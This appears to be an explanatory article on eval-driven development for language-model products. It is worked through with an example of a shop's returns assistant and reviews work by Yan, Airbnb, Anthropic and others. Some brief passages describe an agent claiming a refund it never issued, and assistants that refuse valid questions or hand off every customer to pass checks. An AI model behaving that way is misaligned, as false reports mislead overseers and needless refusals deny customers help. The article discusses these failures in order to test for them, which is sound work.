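# Eval-driven development: testing prompt and model changes in AI products as experiments

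## What eval-driven development is and why AI products need it

Eval-driven development is a way of building products on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The team defines what counts as a good result, tests every change to the product against that definition, and studies the failures to decide what to change next. Practitioners call these tests evals, short for evaluations. Each eval is repeatable and consists of an input, the AI system's output, and a rule for scoring that output.

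*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes the kind of trouble that leads teams to adopt eval-driven development. Rechat, which makes software for estate agents, improved its AI assistant, Lucy, quickly at first by rewriting the prompt. Then progress stalled. Each fix caused new errors elsewhere, the prompt grew long and unwieldy, and the team had little way to measure quality beyond trying a few questions and judging the answers by feel.

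### The parts of an AI product

A simpler product is an assistant for an online kitchen appliance shop that answers customers' questions from the company's own documents. A customer writes, "I opened the blender I bought three weeks ago. Can I still return it?" The software searches the return policy, warranty terms and manuals for relevant passages. It combines those passages with the question and some standing instructions, then sends the text to a language model, which writes the reply. Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The shop takes back opened goods within 30 days for a 10% fee, so a good reply confirms that the customer can return the blender and includes the deadline and the fee.

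The shop did not build the language model. It pays a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. The shop's team can still change a good deal:

- The prompt, meaning the standing instructions: for instance, "answer only from the passages below, and pass the customer to a colleague if they do not settle the question".
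- The model, which the team can swap for a newer, cheaper or faster one.
- Retrieval: which documents the search covers, how the software cuts them into passages, and how many passages reach the model.
- Tools, the functions that the model can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A product whose model decides for itself which tools to use is an agent.
- Settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words.

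A change to any of these can alter replies to questions that nobody considered when making it. Drawing on their work at Airbnb, Girme, Miller and colleagues point out in *Eval-driven development* that the steps can also fail separately. A wrong answer about the blender may mean that the search returned the warranty page, or that the model misread the right page.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

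An ordinary software test checks that a given input produces an exact output. If a customer returns an €80 blender for a 10% fee, the refund code must always produce €72. An AI assistant needs such tests for the code around its model, but the model's replies need a different kind of test. *Eval-driven development*, a post by the web hosting company Vercel, presents evals as an addition to ordinary tests.

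One difficulty is the range of inputs. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly contrasts a hotel website, where users pick dates and cities from menus, with a chat window, where they can type anything. The shop can prepare for questions about return deadlines, but it will also get messages that are harder to anticipate, such as one from a customer whose parcel never arrived and who is moving house next week.

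Outputs vary as well, even when the input does not. A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i that it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A high temperature, T, makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all of the probability, so the same question should get the same reply every time.

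In practice, the same prompt can still produce different replies, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to two causes. The supplier's server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, which slightly affects the token scores, and successive requests may go to different chips. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in scores can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

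*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect on two small, older models. At temperature 0, repeating the same prompt gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new reply. The problem remains in newer models. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the variation is largest in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and some of these do not accept a temperature of 0.

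A differently worded answer isn't necessarily worse, though. Total scores over many questions can stay fairly steady while individual replies change. *MemCode* (2026) ran the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0, and the best and worst totals differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. With 50 questions marked right or wrong, one changed verdict moves the score by two percentage points.

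Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives two measures of how reliably an assistant answers a question over repeated runs. If each run is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k runs are correct with probability pᵏ, and at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 75% and three runs, these are 42% and 98%. Customers expect a support assistant to be correct every time, so the first measure is the relevant one there. The second suits a tool that proposes several solutions and needs only one to work.

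It is also hard to define a "correct" reply. A good reply about the blender can be one sentence or four, and can begin with the fee or the deadline. A test that requires one exact text would reject nearly all good replies, while a test that checks only for "30 days" would accept "You cannot return it, even within 30 days". Some criteria are matters of judgement, such as whether the reply is too curt or whether the assistant should offer to start the return. Criteria also vary by product. The O'Reilly article gives the example of helpfulness, which in a support bot means solving the problem quickly and in a legal assistant means explaining every nuance.

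The team also can't insist that every test pass. Husain calls the pass rate a product decision that depends on which failures a company is willing to tolerate. O'Reilly calculates that a 95% success rate on 5,000 conversations a day leaves 250 failures.

Finally, the supplier may change the model while the shop's own code stays the same. A model name such as gpt-5 is often an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine suppliers. All nine also offered dated or numbered versions that a customer can request by name, but only two published a central list of the version behind each alias. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one described in its published safety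 tests.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. A sudden, large shift in those probabilities suggested that something behind the service had changed. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. None was on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host.

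The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities may not make the replies any worse. The shop has to test the replies to find out whether they got worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, refusals of requests that the model used to accept, and broken output formats among the possible effects of a model change.

### The basic terms, on one example

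Suppose the shop's customers complain that the assistant's replies are too long, so the team rewrites the prompt to ask for shorter ones. Before releasing the new prompt, the team wants to know whether the replies are still correct.

It begins with success criteria, the stated conditions that an output or a release must meet. For the blender question, the criteria might be that the reply gives the correct deadline and fee, contains nothing that the documents do not support, and stays under 80 words. The question and its criteria make one test case, and the test set is the collection of cases on which the team compares versions. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes tend to have effects large enough for a small set to show. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* recommends a few hundred, to cover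 the variety of what users ask.

The team compares the new prompt with a baseline, the version now in use. A harness, the software that runs the test cases, sends every question to both versions, records what happens and collects the scores. It should start each run from a clean state. If one run leaves a refund in the test database, the next may fail only because the order has already been refunded.

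The harness keeps a trace of every run, containing the customer's message, the passages the search returned, any tool calls and their results, and the final reply. A developer can see from the trace that the assistant got the fee wrong because the search never found the page that mentions it.

A grader is anything that scores an output. Program code can count the words, check that links work, or look in the database. Checking the database matters for agents, because an assistant may write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it cannot easily tell whether a paraphrase of the return policy is faithful. The team can check that with an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs by following written instructions, such as "Fail the reply if any statement in it lacks support in the passages". An LLM judge can grade free text, but it makes mistakes,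 so the team has to compare its verdicts with people's. A person can also be the grader, perhaps the head of customer support in this case. Human judgement is the best available, but also the slowest and most expensive.

If the old prompt passes 170 of 200 cases and the new one passes 176, the traces might show that 15 cases that used to fail now pass, while 9 that used to pass now fail. Most of those 9 might be warranty questions where the shorter reply omits a condition. They may be regressions, which are losses of quality that a change causes in something that used to work. Since replies vary between runs, the team would repeat the 9 cases before concluding that the new prompt caused the failures.

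All of this is offline testing, meaning that the team runs the eval before release and without real users. The team can run it after every change, and no customer sees a bad reply. But the results can mislead if the cases don't resemble what customers ask. An A/B test randomly assigns real users to two versions and compares outcomes. The shop could give half its visitors the new prompt and count how many in each group still have to contact a human agent. Anthropic notes that an A/B test needs enough traffic, takes days or weeks, and shows less about why a result changed. Husain runs inexpensive code checks on nearly every change and keeps A/B tests for significant ones.

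### Testing a product and benchmarking a model

The word "evals" also covers tests of models on their own. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* distinguishes tests developers write for their own application from public benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) calls tests of a particular product or workflow "contextual evals" and tests of a model's general abilities "frontier evals".

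A benchmark can help the shop decide which models to try, but it contains no question about the shop's 10% fee and doesn't test the shop's search, documents or prompt. Eugene Yan (2023) wrote in *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products* that MMLU makes little sense as a product eval unless the product deals with school exams.

A benchmark score depends on more than the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. A researcher at the company then found faults in the tasks and the grading, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around it, the model scored 95%. A team that compares two models on its own test set can be misled in the same way. If it tuned the prompt for the old model, the new one may do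 badly because of problems that a few wording changes would fix.

### Where the name comes from

The name is modeled on test-driven development, in which programmers write a test, watch it fail, and then write code until it passes. Yan used the phrase "Eval Driven Development" in July 2023 for collecting task-specific cases and rerunning them as the system changes. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024) brought the longer form, "evaluation-driven development", into academic work. Chip Huyen's book *AI Engineering* introduces the practice as an adaptation of test-driven development, according to *Notes on ‘AI Engineering’ (Chip Huyen) chapter 4* (2025). Vercel, Airbnb's engineers and Google's web.dev, in *Evaluation-driven development*, have all used the name in titles. According to the O'Reilly article, the word "evals" was barely known in early 2025, and people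 now use it too loosely, for anything from an LLM judge to a model benchmark.

Arize's *What Is Evaluation-Driven Development?* calls the name "emerging vocabulary, not settled industry terminology". It describes a process that, like test-driven development, defines the measure before building the feature. The results are less certain, though, because scores vary between identical runs and a test may fail because of a fault in the grader.

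People who use the term also disagree about when to write evals. OpenAI's guide uses it to mean little more than testing early and often. Anthropic uses it to mean writing evals for planned abilities before the agent has them. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) use the stricter sense and answer "Generally no", arguing that a team cannot foresee how a language model will fail and will waste effort on errors that never occur. They recommend reading outputs first and then writing graders for the errors found. They make an exception for rules that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors. Their disagreement with Anthropic is smaller than it seems, since Anthropic would also draw the first test cases from real failures where these exist.

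Many of these writers have something to sell. Husain's post says he is a consultant and announces a course in a footnote. Arize sells software for recording traces and running evals. Anthropic argues that teams with evals can move to a new model in days while others need weeks, and it earns money when customers adopt its new models. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June the company said it would close its own Evals platform and recommended Promptfoo to the platform's users. These writers' advice may still be sound, and Husain tells readers to use the tools they already have before buying special ones. But he, Vercel and Anthropic rely mainly on accounts of their own products and clients to support the claim that evals speed up development.

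## Eugene Yan's essay: the claim that evals are the scientific method

In April 2025 Eugene Yan published *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, a short essay for teams that respond to bad outputs by adding another tool, metric or LLM judge. Yan argues that these teams should fix how they work instead, and calls building evals "simply the scientific method in disguise". O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* makes the same complaint about teams that expect a dashboard of LLM judges to solve their quality problems.

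The essay describes a cycle. In the appliance shop from the previous section, it would run like this:

1. Observe. The team reads customers' questions, the assistant's replies and what customers did next, and notes where the assistant fails.
2. Label. It marks a sample of replies as passes or failures, giving priority to the problematic ones. Yan's ideal is half passes and half failures, across the whole range of questions.
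3. Hypothesise. It proposes a cause for a failure. Perhaps the search does not return the relevant passage, or the model struggles with long and partly contradictory instructions.
4. Experiment. It changes the prompt, the search or the model and compares the result with a baseline. Yan adds that a good experiment defines in advance which outcomes would confirm or refute the hypothesis.
5. Measure. It counts whether accuracy rose, whether defects fell, or whether the new version won more side-by-side comparisons.
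6. Decide. It keeps a change that worked. After one that didn't, it returns to the errors, refines the hypothesis and tries again.

Yan also likens the practice to test-driven development, and writes that machine-learning teams have done much the same "for decades" under other names. The essay has no data or worked case to support these claims, and it ends with a discount code for Husain and Shankar's course. A later post, *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025), adds an anecdote in which a team spent about four weeks building its evals and harness, then ran dozens of experiments in the next two weeks and a few hundred over the following months. The post gives no figures for how much the product improved.

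### What machine-learning teams already did

The claim about machine learning is the easiest to accept. Teams that train models usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and save the test set to estimate how the chosen version will do on new data. The validation score would overstate its performance, because they chose that version for scoring well on the same cases.

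O'Reilly's article on prototypes that never become products also says evaluation-driven development "isn't anything new". Husain's slides for *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* match each step with an older practice: reading outputs to find patterns is exploratory data analysis, and generating test cases is experimental design. Yan's later post borrows the older practice of splitting data. It recommends using 75% of the labelled examples to write an LLM judge's instructions and the other 25% to check the judge.

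The product fits the pattern less well. The shop bought its model, so it may have no training set. If the team scores every change to the prompt on the same cases, as Yan recommends, those cases are a validation set. The shop has no test set in the older sense unless it also holds back some questions.

Correct answers are also harder to define in advance than they are for a model that recognises cats in photographs. The O'Reilly article describes an education start-up, a composite of several real projects, that generated 100 exchanges with its assistant, had experts review the replies, and used the ones they accepted as reference answers. When a later version's reply differed from the reference, a reviewer had to check whether it was wrong or only worded differently.

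### The resemblance to test-driven development

Yan sums up the link to test-driven development in a caption: "First, write some evals; then, build systems that pass those evals." Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, defines it more narrowly in *Canon TDD*. A programmer lists the situations the new code should handle, turns exactly one into a runnable test, and changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass. The programmer then tidies up if necessary and takes the next item. New situations go on the list as they come up. Beck considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests at the start, because getting the first one to pass may change a decision the others depend on.

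Husain and Shankar object to writing evals first because nobody can foresee how a language model will fail. Beck's programmer can't foresee everything either, and adds tests along the way. Their objection therefore applies to a team that writes a full set of evals before it has seen any output, which Beck would also advise against. Yan starts his cycle from outputs, but when he discusses test-driven development he wants success criteria before the feature exists. A team can do both by writing down the few criteria it is sure of, trying a simple prompt, and adding cases as it reads the replies.

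Beck's rule that all previous tests must pass does not apply to evals. The shop's shorter prompt fixed 15 cases and broke 9, and the team has to decide whether the fixes outweigh the failures. Beck also warns against copying a program's output into the test as the expected answer, because the test then no longer checks the program independently. The start-up in O'Reilly's example came close to doing this, and only the experts' review of each reply kept the check independent.

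### Shewhart, Deming and the improvement cycle

People compared making products with doing science long before there was software. Moen and Norman (2010), in *Circling Back*, trace the idea to the statistician Walter Shewhart, who wrote in 1939 that specification, production and inspection correspond to making a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. In 1950 W. Edwards Deming, who had edited Shewhart's lectures, took a version to Japan in which a company designs a product, makes it, sells it, tests it in service, and starts again. By 1993 this had become plan-do-study-act. The team plans a change, tries it, preferably on a small scale, and studies the results. The last step is to "adopt the change, abandon it or run through the cycle again", which is nearly how Yan's cycle ends.

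A rival version, plan-do-check-act, grew up in Japan. In this version, the team checks the results and, if they are satisfactory, makes the solution standard. Deming called it a "corruption" of his cycle. Moen writes in *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle* that plan-do-check-act is for implementation and compliance, while plan-do-study-act is for testing and learning. In 1991 Moen and two co-authors added to the planning step a requirement that the team predict the result and state the theory behind the prediction, so that it can later compare the prediction with the result. Moen worked with Deming for years and is hardly neutral, but his distinction is useful. A team that changes a prompt, sees a higher score and releases the change has checked the result, but it has studied the result only if it made a specific prediction and learned whether that prediction was right.

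Shewhart also had a method for telling a real change from ordinary variation, and Yan's essay lacks one. On a control chart, an inspector plots the averages of small groups of measurements in the order the factory made the items. The inspector looks for a cause when an average falls outside limits that a stable process would cross only about three times in a thousand. Shewhart tried this on 204 measurements of electrical insulation in groups of four. Some averages fell outside the limits, and further research identified causes, which were then removed. When he shuffled the same 204 numbers, the signal disappeared. The shop could similarly lose a signal by ignoring the order of its results. If its supplier changes the model on a Tuesday, daily pass rates may show a drop that a monthly average hides.

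### What a randomised experiment adds

Deming's "test it in service" involves real customers but no random assignment. If the shop released its new prompt in December and compared the results with November's, Christmas shoppers could account for any difference. An A/B test avoids this by assigning customers at random, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the prompt, including things nobody recorded. Yan asks for "a baseline or control condition", which an offline test or an A/B test can supply, but the essay does not mention random assignment.

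Either method can show that a change raised the score, but not why. If the new prompt is shorter, has an added example and puts the instructions in a different order, even a perfect A/B test measures only the combined effect of the three changes. That is not enough for Yan's cycle, which includes a hypothesis about the cause of the failure.

### Testing whether retrieval is to blame

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 40 questions about returns wrong. For example, it tells the customer with the blender that returns are free within 14 days. The team thinks this happens because the search fails to find the return policy. If so, the assistant should answer correctly when the team gives the model the policy directly.

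The team can test this in an afternoon. For each of the 40 questions, it replaces the passages from the search with the correct ones, chosen by hand, and leaves the prompt, model and settings alone. It also reruns the 40 questions with the original passages, because replies vary and some will pass the second time with no change.

If 6 of the 40 pass on the plain rerun and 30 pass with the right passages, retrieval accounts for most of the failures, and improving the search is likely to help. The 10 that still fail need another explanation. If only 8 had passed with the right passages, the team would have had little reason to rebuild its search.

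Suppose the team instead rewrites the prompt to tell the model to read carefully, be accurate, and pass the customer to a colleague when in doubt. The score on the full test set rises from 160 to 172 out of 200. The team may well want to keep the rewrite, but it has learned nothing about retrieval. The model may be reading good passages more carefully. Or the search may be as bad as before, and the model may be handing customers over whenever it fails, which the grader accepts.

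Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the difference precise. For a hypothesis H and a result E,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose the team starts at even odds that retrieval is the main cause. It thinks a big improvement with hand-picked passages has a probability of 0.8 if retrieval is the main cause and 0.1 if it isn't. Seeing that improvement moves the odds to 8 to 1. A higher score after the general rewrite might have a probability of 0.6 either way, so seeing one would leave the odds unchanged.

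Published error counts suggest that the team should not be too sure of its first guess about the cause of an error. In an analysis of 200 errors by one question-answering system, *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% to retrieval and 31% to the model answering wrongly despite having the correct evidence. Most of the others arose when the system checked whether it had found enough evidence.

Researchers call the hand-picked test "oracle retrieval". In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) used 150 questions about company filings. They searched all the filings, then only the correct filing, then only the correct pages, with the same model and prompt throughout. They note that answer accuracy alone cannot separate retrieval errors from generation errors. They also found that a search often reaches the right filing but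 misses the right page. The shop should therefore supply the passage that contains the fee, because a search limited to the right 60-page manual could still miss it.

A model can also have the right passage and fail to use it. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave small models questions they could not answer unaided, each with a passage containing the answer. The best model, with seven billion parameters, answered 14.6% correctly, or about 21% with more lenient marking. These models were small and older, so the result is weak evidence of how the model the shop would buy would perform.

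Pandey chose the passages because the answer's text appeared somewhere in them, so some may also have lacked the information needed to answer the question. A passage can contain "30 days" without being about returns. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared that kind of text match with human judgements of whether a passage held enough information to answer the question. The two agreed on 81% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

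Joren and colleagues found that the larger models of the time did well when the context was sufficient, but still made some mistakes. Leading models were also right 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so a correct reply is weak evidence that the search worked.

The fault may also lie in an earlier step, when the software converts documents into text. Databricks, a data software company, built *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) from almost a century of US Treasury bulletins, many of them scans with complicated tables. Agents using the best models of March 2026 answered 34.1% of its questions correctly on average. Giving them a better-structured version of the same documents raised their scores by 16.1% in relative terms. Databricks sells the tool that made that version, but the result plausibly applies to the shop. If the conversion scrambled the fee table, passages copied from the converted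 text would contain the same errors, so the team should copy them from the original.

Running the test by hand on every failure takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a shortcut that uses two scores from the trace. If the retrieved passages lack what the answer needed, the rule attributes the failure to retrieval; if they have it but do not support the reply, it attributes the failure to generation. If both scores are fine, a person checks the reference answer and the judge. On 600 simulated errors with known causes, the rule picked the right cause 91% of the time, though real traces are likely to be messier.

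Agents are harder to diagnose because they search several times and each search depends on the one before. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a false fact in the documents an agent retrieved at a known step, then let it continue. In 51 runs that went wrong after a fault at the second step, an LLM judge that read the trace identified the right step 49% of the time. Repairing one step at a time and asking for a new answer, much as the shop would, identified it 59% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Both methods were given the correct answer, which a team investigating a new complaint may not have. A repair made by hand is therefore a good test for the shop's single search, but a much weaker one for an agent whose searches build on each other.

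### Objections to the comparison with science

A product team might want a better assistant without needing to know why it improved. Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues (2019), in *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?*, distinguish local projects, which mainly aim to secure a change, from research, which mainly aims to evaluate and to advance knowledge. The shop can reasonably release a prompt that does better in a fair comparison, whatever the reason. But Moen and Norman argue that improvement in one test is not enough, because the team needs to predict whether the change will still help under different conditions. The shop's conditions change whenever it adds products or its supplier updates the model. Knowing the cause also matters more when the remedy takes a lot of work, since a new sentence in the prompt is quick to try but rebuilding the search may take weeks.

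It is also doubtful whether most teams have a hypothesis in Yan's sense. Knudsen and colleagues reviewed 120 healthcare projects from 2015 and 2016 that used plan-do-study-act. Of these, 98% reported improvement, but only 27% had set a numerical target and reached it. Of the 72 projects that documented their cycles well enough to analyse, 26 explained why they expected the change to work, 10 tried it on a small scale first, and only 3 had all four features the reviewers looked for. The projects were published and reported their own results, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how well the method works.

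Knudsen and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have done more than they wrote down, and that people who try to improve something always have some theory in mind. But an unwritten theory is easy to adjust afterwards. If the shop's score rises after the rewrite, someone will believe they had expected it. The team can prevent this by writing one sentence beforehand, such as "If retrieval is the cause, at least 25 of these 40 will pass with the right passages."

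The half-and-half sample raises a statistical problem. Cases that a team picked because they failed cannot show how often the product fails in use, and they can even make a harmful change look good. Let π be the share of questions that the old version fails, f the fraction of those failures that the new version fixes, and b the fraction of good replies that it breaks. The new failure rate is

π(1 − f) + (1 − π)b

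Suppose the new version fixes 30% of the failures and breaks 2% of the good replies. On a test set split evenly between failures and good replies, the failure rate falls from 50% to 36%. But if the assistant fails on 5% of customers' questions, its failure rate there rises to 5.4%, because good replies outnumber failures 19 to 1.

Yan's later post still gives a good reason to collect failures. A set with hundreds of labels but only five failures is of little use for checking whether an LLM judge catches defects, so the post recommends at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more examples. To get them, Yan suggests running weaker models or using an existing judge to select likely failures for people to label. Both are sensible ways to find failures to study, but the share of failures in the resulting set can't be used to estimate how often the product fails. The shop needs a separate random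 sample of real questions for that.

The same post shows how large such a sample has to be. If a proportion p of n outputs are defective, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 3% of 200 outputs are defective, the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate is 0.6% to 5.4%, so a team that requires a rate below 5% cannot yet say it has met the requirement. With 400 outputs and the same 3%, the upper end falls to 4.7%, and the team can say it has met the requirement.

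## Airbnb: setting success criteria before building

A release rule such as "fewer than 5% of replies may be defective" only works if the team has agreed what a defect is. Girme and colleagues at Airbnb, the holiday-rental company, want teams to define defects early, and to write down what they are trying to improve and what conditions a release must meet.

They are less strict about the order than this suggests. They concede that the team may need to look at some data before the answers become clear, and their "one rule" is to build a prototype, run 100 examples through it and read the outputs. The individual metrics should come from the errors the team finds. The appliance shop could decide on the first day that its assistant must never promise a refund that the policy rules out, but it would probably have to read some replies to discover that the assistant often forgets the 10% fee.

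Girme and colleagues prefer three to five LLM judges, each looking for one kind of error, to 20 or 30 noisy ones. They give no data for these numbers, but arithmetic supports a small set. Suppose each judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies, and the judges err independently. A good reply passes all k judges with probability 0.95ᵏ, which is 81% for four judges and 28% for 25. Judges that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes, so the real drop would be smaller. A team with 25 judges would still spend a lot of time on false alarms.

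They also want one named person to make the final decision on whether an output is good, after colleagues have discussed the hard cases. If experts disagree about a label, the team should resolve the disagreement before automating anything.

### Turning "helpful" into something testable

Everyone at the shop would agree that the assistant should be helpful, but two people could disagree about whether a particular reply was. Girme and colleagues give a similar example of a bad instruction, one that asks a judge whether an explanation is "readable and up to our standards". They argue that if people can't apply a rubric consistently, a language model won't either.

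Their remedy is to keep asking the product manager two questions: is this output better or worse than that one, and what exactly is wrong with it? Suppose the shop's head of customer support compares two replies to the customer with the three-week-old blender:

- "Yes, you can return it. Our returns page explains how."
- "Yes, you have nine days left. We keep a 10% fee, so you would get €72 back."

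She prefers the second, because the first leaves the customer to look up the deadline and the fee. That reason is close to a criterion: a reply about a return must state the deadline and the fee. After 20 or 30 such comparisons, the team might have a handful of criteria, such as "answers the question the customer asked" and "asks for an order number only if it needs one".

The team then needs to test each criterion. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The head of support and a colleague could grade the same 20 replies separately and rewrite any criterion on which they differ. For example, they might disagree about whether "10% fee" is enough to state the cost or the reply must give the amount in euros. The team should decide which it requires and record that in the rubric.

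According to Anthropic, Descript, which makes video-editing software, defined success for its editing agent by three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". The first two are much easier to test than the third.

Airbnb's post includes a simplified rubric for one judge, which scores the readability of short explanations about homes. An explanation gets 1 if it reads cleanly and 0 if it has any listed fault, such as a pushy tone, internal jargon, bullet points or missing articles. "The listing mentions a pool!" gets 0 because it uses the internal term "listing" and an exclamation mark.

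Even this rubric is debatable. One of its examples of a good explanation begins "Host mentions a pool", without the article before "Host" that the grammar rule seems to require. The rubric also combines tone, grammar and formatting in one score, although the post recommends one judge per dimension. Code could check the punctuation more cheaply than a judge.

### From 100 replies to a set of checks

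Girme and colleagues then work through an example of an assistant that answers questions about a travel platform's support policies. They call the example "fictionalized and simplified", so its numbers illustrate the method and are not results. In the example, the team runs 100 inputs through a prototype, reads every reply and finds four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Replies out of 100 | Check that the team adds |
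|---|---|---|
| Policy details that are not in the source documents | 15 | An LLM judge for faithfulness, using a different model from the assistant |
| Correct but wordy answers | 8 | Length limits in code, and an LLM judge for conciseness |
| Refusals of valid questions | 5 | None mentioned |
| Broken JSON, a data format that other software must be able to read | 3 | Code that validates the format |

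An expert labels 60 replies so that the team can check the judges' verdicts against the expert's. The Honeycomb case covers this step in detail. The team improves the search, and unsupported policy details become much rarer. The eval grows to 5,000 examples.

After release, the software takes a 5% sample of live traffic every day, strips out identifying details and runs the same code checks and judges on it. People read the replies that a check flags. The product manager reviews the results once a week, and new kinds of failure become new evals.

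The live sample matters because 100 replies are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. If a failure affects 1% of replies, the chance that none of 100 replies shows it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A service that sends 10,000 replies a day would run the checks on 500 of them. But the checks flag only the failures they were written to find, so reviewers should also read some replies that passed every check to discover new kinds of failure.

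### Testing for the opposite mistake

The example has no check for refusals, which is a bigger gap than you would expect from only five cases. An assistant that refused every question in one short, correctly formatted sentence would pass every check in the example, because its answers would be concise, use valid JSON and contain no invented policy details.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it added web search to Claude.ai, its chat product. If a team tests only whether the model searches when it should, it may end up with a model that searches for nearly everything. Anthropic therefore tested questions that needed a search, such as one about the weather, along with questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

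The shop could do the same with 50 questions that its documents cover and 50 that they don't. For the second group, the assistant should pass the customer to a colleague. An assistant that answers everything would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, and one that passes every customer to a colleague would get the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the team should report the two scores separately and set a release condition for each.

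Anthropic also separates tests of new abilities from tests for regressions. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate, because they cover what the agent still does badly. Regression tests cover what it already does well and should pass nearly every time. Once an agent passes almost all the tests of a new ability, those tests can "graduate" into the regression set.

Combining the two in one score can hide damage. Suppose the shop has 40 difficult questions about exchanging faulty goods and 160 routine ones about returns. A new prompt raises the number of correct answers on exchanges from 12 to 20 and lowers the number on returns from 158 to 152. The total rises from 170 to 172, although the assistant now gets six more routine questions wrong. A sensible release rule would tolerate a low score on exchanges, if the assistant hands those customers to a colleague, but not the drop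 on returns.

Anthropic writes tests for planned abilities in advance, partly to find out quickly whether a new model has made a feature possible. Writing a test also forces people to be specific. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing a test reveals the difference.

The drawback is that nobody has yet seen a system pass the test, so the test itself may be faulty. Anthropic finds that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task to show that a correct answer can pass. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions got worse marks than models that ignored the target.

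### Can people state their criteria in advance?

A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but people may still change their minds about what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Shankar, the lead author, joins Husain in advising most teams against writing evals first.

The researchers recruited nine people through Twitter who had experience building products on language models. Each received a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the model's outputs for 100 tweets. The prompt instructed the model to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Participants used a tool called EvalGen to choose criteria and mark outputs as good or bad. GPT-4 wrote candidate checks, and the tool selected those that best matched the participants' marks. Participants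 had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

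After noticing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", another participant became unsure whether the rule against hashtags forbade that. Two others disagreed about this. One wanted Nike left out altogether, while the other objected only to the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

The participant who was unsure about "Nike" had found a question that the rule left open, and answering it would make the rule clearer. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule, by contrast, lowered a standard after seeing the model miss it. They may have been right to do so if the original rule was needlessly strict. But if a team relaxes its criteria whenever its product fails them, it can't use those criteria to tell whether the product is ready to release.

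The study was small, and its participants had answered a call for people interested in this problem. They had less than an hour to work on somebody else's task, and had no customers to consider. A support manager who has handled returns for ten years may have more stable criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because people adjust their criteria to the outputs they see, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this to the way courts never finish working out what a law means. Their argument is plausible, but the sessions were too short to test it.

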